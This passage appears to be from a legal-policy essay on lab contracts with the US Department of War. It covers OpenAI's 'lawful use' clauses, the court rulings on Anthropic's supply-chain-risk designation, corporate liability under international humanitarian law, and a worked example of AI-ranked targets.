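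The published text also doesn't specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice the Department will decide first. If OpenAI thought a series of strikes was disproportionate and the Department disagreed, OpenAI could claim breach of contract, but to succeed it would have to prove a violation of IHL. Naming IHL in the clause would have made clear that both parties had it in mind, though it would not have forbidden anything that "lawful" allows. The contract could then have set out how to resolve disagreements about IHL.

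The next sentence bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Any requirement for human control would thus have to come mainly from Department policy, above all Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is not clear that this amounts to "human control". The clause is therefore narrower than the red line OpenAI announced alongside it, which unconditionally rules out directing autonomous weapons.

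The same sentence bars the system from taking over other important decisions if those laws and policies "require approval by a human decisionmaker". If Department policy requires a commander to approve a strike, OpenAI's model may not replace the commander. This has some value because a breach of military policy also becomes a breach of contract. But it adds no new approval requirement, and a model can still draw up the target list that the commander approves.

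The contract then cites Directive 3000.09 for the requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing to ensure that the systems "perform as intended in realistic environments". The directive also requires people who use such weapons to follow the law of war, but the clause cites it only for testing, and a system can perform as intended even in an unlawful attack.

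A second paragraph, on intelligence and policing, is much more specific. It names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military for domestic law enforcement. So the lawyers who drafted the contract could name particular laws when they wanted to.

The amendment that OpenAI published on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the amendment followed a widespread backlash over surveillance, and the parties had not yet formally signed it on 3 March. Public pressure had produced better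 privacy terms for Americans within days, but the new wording does not mention weapons or targeting.

### OpenAI's reply and its critics

OpenAI argues that the clause is only one layer of protection. The Department reaches its models through the cloud and can't install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and outputs for prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the government, and the company can terminate the contract if the Department breaks it. The company also says the contract holds the Department to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons that were in force at signing, so the Department could not loosen the terms by rewriting its own rules.

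If this description is accurate, OpenAI is far more able to notice misuse than Anthropic was. Running models only in the cloud makes them hard to use in a drone that must operate without a data link, but it doesn't hinder their use in target selection, which analysts can do from a headquarters. A classifier might catch an attempt to steer a weapon, but it could hardly determine whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive, because that depends on facts about the target that may never appear in a prompt.

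The published text only partly supports the point about fixed standards. The contract dates Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 when it discusses testing, but gives no date when it mentions cases where "Department policy requires human control", so the Department could argue that this phrase refers to whatever the policy is at the time. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Department planned to change the directive's rule on human judgment. The full contract might settle whether the standards are fixed.

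OpenAI's critics have not been able to read that contract. The Intercept (2026) called it "the only proof that matters" and noted that neither the company nor the government would release it. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the Department's business, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI asks outsiders to trust safeguards they can't examine. The documents released in September did little to change that because the government had redacted the oversight section.

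### Eight agreements in May

On 1 May 2026 the Department announced agreements to run AI on classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic and Meta were not among them. According to Warren, the Department disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". In her letter, she asked for the full text of each agreement by 20 July. She also asked whether the eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and how the Department checks targeting information that AI generates.

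Without the contract texts, it is impossible to tell whether Google or xAI obtained conditions similar to OpenAI's. It is also unclear how much the word "lawful" restricts the Department. Warren calls the war against Iran illegal, yet the Department used commercial AI to fight it. Whether going to war is legal is a separate question from whether each attack is legal under IHL, but in both cases the Department acts on its own view of the law unless a court or Congress stops it.

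### Two rulings under two statutes

On 27 February, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March the Department issued formal designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

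The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The court found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. The ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

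Joel Thayer (2026) responded to the ruling for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from someone else, which the judgment allows, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier, especially one that could not control the model after delivery.

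On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Department would need new versions. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

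Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it required deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being designated a threat. The majority's reasoning could also apply to a lab that trained its model to refuse requests it considered unlawful under IHL, since a good motive would be no defence.

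The cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, and no victim of an attack was a party to them. Neither court decided who is responsible for a violation of international humanitarian law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stays in force.

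## Do the companies carry legal duties of their own?

IHL imposes almost no duties on companies themselves. Executives and engineers can be criminally liable if they knowingly help a military commit war crimes, and in some countries so can the company. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set the broadest expectations, but no court enforces them.

### What IHL asks of a supplier

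In the Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* (2024), Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law in Amsterdam, sets out the narrow view that companies have no obligations of their own under IHL. Most international lawyers still think corporations lack legal personality, the status an entity needs to hold rights and duties under international law. The only IHL treaty provision that directly refers to companies forbids them to misuse the red cross emblem. The duty to "ensure respect" for IHL by others falls on states alone.

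*International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, accepts that in principle IHL places no obligations on a technology company itself, but says it can bind the company's personnel. An engineer who helps carry out a cyberattack in a war must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, as a soldier must.

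An engineer in San Francisco who trains a general-purpose model for millions of customers has little connection to any particular war, but one who works at a combatant command and adjusts how the model ranks targets during a campaign has a much closer one. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment provides for engineers at such commands, so how closely a lab's engineers are connected to a war probably matters more for the lab than the debate over corporate personality.

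States are supposed to fill the gap, and Greipl and colleagues suggest they can do so through ordinary business regulation. But a government has little incentive to regulate a supplier strictly when the customer is its own military.

### When staff and data centres lose protection

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. And it must be designed to support one side against another. Making and selling weapons does not count, and Greipl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cyber tools. Training a model and licensing it to an army would presumably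 be treated the same way. Defending a military network might count, and so might the embedded engineer's work on a target list.

Under the separate test for buildings, a data centre becomes a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage. Greipl and colleagues note that the second condition can be hard to meet because networks can reroute traffic immediately.

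*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) cites reports from 3 March that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. It says this is believed to be the first direct military attack on one of the giant US cloud companies. An analysis published by Just Security concludes that the law of armed conflict governed the strikes, whether or not Iran had a right to use force. Whether the sites were lawful targets depends largely on what military work, if any, they were doing. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a centre serving both civilian and military customers may be a legitimate target. Greipl and colleagues advise companies to keep civilian and military customers on separate systems where feasible, but they expect some companies to resist because of the expense.

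### Complicity in someone else's crime

Complicity is legal responsibility for helping someone else commit a crime. Courts disagree about whether the helper must act purposely or only knowingly. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. An executive who sells a model for revenue, aware that the customer may commit war crimes with it, arguably lacks that purpose. But lawyers dispute whether the statute requires the helper to want the crime itself or only to intend to give the help.

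The international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone required only that helpers knew they were assisting a crime, as long as the assistance had a substantial effect. In 1946 a British military court took a similar approach when it convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to the SS, and his deputy. It acquitted a technician who had no control over the sales. Dutch courts later convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas.

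The ICC can't try a company, because the Rome Statute gives it jurisdiction only over natural persons. The United States has not joined the court, but the ICC can try Americans for crimes committed on a member state's territory. Some national courts allow charges against companies. France's highest court ruled in 2021 that the cement company Lafarge could be charged with complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that knowledge of the crimes was enough for complicity. The Lieber Institute describes a Swedish trial, still under way in 2024, of two executives of the oil company Lundin. Prosecutors alleged that the company had asked Sudan's government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that troops would have to seize the area by force.

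US law punishes those who aid federal offences, including war crimes. But a case against a lab over a US strike seems very unlikely, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute a supplier for helping the US armed forces. Supplying a language model also differs from supplying poison gas in what the supplier is likely to know. Tesch knew what the SS was doing with his gas, but a lab whose model both summarises reports and sorts targets for one customer may know only that some of the work is military.

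### What victims can claim in US courts

Victims might sue a supplier themselves, but in June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out one of the main ways to do so. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system that helped China's government find, arrest and torture them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate "the law of nations". The Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new grounds for suing under that statute, so nobody can use it to claim damages for aiding and abetting such violations.

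One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" another to torture. Eight justices agreed that the Act does not cover aiding and abetting. It would not have helped victims of a US strike anyway, because it covers only people acting under the authority of a foreign nation.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* says the ruling "largely closed" the door to such liability. The decision removed a remedy but did not declare the conduct lawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that everyone agreed Cisco would have violated universally recognised norms if the allegations were true. The ruling does not cover criminal prosecutions or cases in foreign courts.

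A victim's family could still bring an ordinary claim that the product was defective. The lab's first defence would be *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that this happened because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

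The defence fits a lab imperfectly. The Court said it would not apply if the government had simply ordered stock helicopters by model number, since no official would have chosen the hatch. A model trained for the general public looks much like a stock helicopter. A version built to the Department's requirements has a better claim to protection, but it is hard to write precise specifications for behaviour that emerges from training. The duty to warn also gives a lab a good reason to disclose known error rates. *Boyle* is a defence only to civil claims, so a lab could not use it against a criminal charge.

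A different legal argument may protect suppliers better in combat cases. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs authorised force in wartime. A family from Minab suing a lab would have to overcome that argument.

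### The UN Guiding Principles and Microsoft

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in 2011. They do not bind companies, but they set the standard that many companies say they follow. Under them, a company is responsible for respecting human rights whether or not the state meets its own obligations. Meta could not satisfy them just by declaring, as Clegg did, that countries are responsible for lawful deployment.

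The main task is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for any harm to people that is linked to its products. In armed conflict, companies should do more of it and also respect the standards of international humanitarian law. The Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) acknowledges that a company may not see what a government does with its services, so it advises checking the customer's human rights record and asking in advance whether the company will have any meaningful way to prevent misuse. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a company should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance and consider leaving if it lacks the influence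 to prevent harm.

Microsoft acted along these lines in 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. According to IHRB, three sources from the unit told reporters that it had used the data to plan airstrikes. An earlier internal review had cleared Microsoft, but the company then commissioned a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling.

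The investigators did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They reviewed financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled specific cloud and AI services. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians, and did not mention IHL.

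Microsoft announced in June 2026 that the inquiry had ended, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stronger reviews before national security contracts and describes a channel for staff to raise concerns anonymously. The company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

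The case shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer during a war. It is weaker evidence that due diligence works, since journalists found the problem and Microsoft's first review missed it. Microsoft's summary also cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. The Guiding Principles may be only part of the reason Microsoft acted, because IHRB reports that storing the data in Europe had exposed the company to EU law. A US lab that refuses its own government takes a bigger risk than Microsoft did, as Anthropic's designation shows.

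### Elected governments and vendors' limits

There is a serious argument against asking companies to do any of this. A decision to use force can kill thousands of people and commit a whole country, so it should rest with people voters can remove. Congress controls the military's money, inspectors general investigate it, and courts-martial can imprison its members. A lab's chief executive faces none of these checks. If an army depends on a capability that only a few companies supply, any one of them could end an operation for reasons of conscience, commercial interest or foreign pressure, and the soldiers left exposed would have no recourse. In 2022 Elon Musk, whom no Ukrainian had elected, declined to extend Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

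*The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, reports the Pentagon's position that if a use is lawful under domestic and international law, a private company should not override that determination. They respond by asking who interprets the law and what happens when interpretations diverge. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon decides what is lawful, even though the word "lawful" is supposed to limit the Pentagon itself.

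A limit agreed in advance is different from a veto, because the government can read it, reject it and buy from someone else before any operation depends on it. Anthropic's two limits were agreed in advance, and the company had no means of switching Claude off. The people most at risk from a US air campaign can't vote in US elections, so democratic accountability protects them only indirectly.

This reply works well for fixed limits but much less well for limits that require a company's judgment during a war. If officers must ask the company for permission, or the company can withdraw service because it disagrees about proportionality, it has something close to a veto. The same is true if every capable lab insists on the same limit, because the government then has no other supplier. Companies' limits are therefore easiest to defend when they are few, public and clear enough for both sides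 to apply without consulting each other.

### A worked example: 100 buildings and one clinic

Suppose a military asks a lab's model to rank 100 buildings as targets. The model is right about 94 and wrong about 6, including a working clinic. Officers approve the whole list in an afternoon, and a missile destroys the clinic.

The state answers for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. IHL applies to each attack separately and requires feasible checks on each target, so an accuracy of 94% does not settle whether the state broke the law. Comparing the target list with a register of medical sites might take minutes, so skipping that step would probably be a breach. The state's position would be worse if earlier tests had revealed about six errors in every hundred, because it would then have known that an unchecked list was likely to contain civilian buildings. The state would have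 to investigate and, if it had broken the law, make reparation.

The commander who approved the strike would probably be guilty of a war crime if they knew about the clinic beforehand, but usually not if they were merely careless, because war crimes generally require intent. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The military found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but it did not call this a war crime because the strike on a hospital was unintentional. It disciplined 16 people without criminal charges. Recklessness, which falls between intent and carelessness, was enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal in cases of attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute seems to require more.

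The operator, here the analyst who ran the model and passed on its list, is responsible for what they personally knew and did. If they noticed a red crescent on the clinic's roof and didn't report it, they could face discipline, and possibly prosecution if they meant the strike to go ahead. They could not blame the model for a check that was their job.

The lab bears the least legal responsibility. IHL places no duty on it as a company. Complicity requires a crime by someone else, so the lab cannot be complicit in an honest mistake, however badly its model performed. The combat reasoning from the airliner case would be an obstacle to a civil claim, though the lab's defense under *Boyle* would be much weaker if it had hidden the error rate. Under the Guiding Principles, the lab should still find out what went wrong, press the military to check its lists, and help provide a remedy if it contributed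 to the harm.

Bechrakis's *Code of War* argues that AI spreads decisions along a chain from designer to commander, and that criminal law should examine design choices as well as the final act. That would help hold a lab responsible if it sold a model it knew mistook clinics for barracks, but it would do little when several people were each a little careless and none of them committed a crime.

### Is a lab safer if it can see?

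Now suppose the lab learns after the strike that its model keeps misidentifying clinics. It also learns that the commander knows this and still approves lists without checks, accepting that more clinics will be hit. The commander may now be committing war crimes, and the lab is still supplying the model. A court could find the lab's executives complicit if it applied the knowledge test, but probably would not if it required purpose.

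A company that can't read the military's prompts can plausibly claim it did not know, which seems to give labs a reason to avoid looking, but ignorance is an unreliable defence. In many legal systems, including the American one, a person who strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it can be treated as having known it. A lab can also learn from press reports what its own systems don't show, as Microsoft did. Smith thanked The Guardian for drawing on sources with information that Microsoft "could not access".

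Seeing more of how a customer uses its model reduces a lab's legal risk if the lab can act on what it learns. The risk comes from continuing to help after learning of a crime, and a lab that warns the customer, fixes the fault or stops supplying has a record to show a court. A lab is most exposed when it receives detailed logs but has no contractual right to act on them. Microsoft's experience also suggests that a lab can learn a good deal from billing and usage records without reading every prompt.

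However, a right to stop supplying in the middle of a war is the main concern of the democratic argument. A contract could reduce this concern by letting the lab pause a single faulty function, such as target ranking, and requiring it to report the problem immediately to an inspector general with access to the strike records. The lab would then act on what it knows about its own model, and a public official would judge whether the strikes were lawful.
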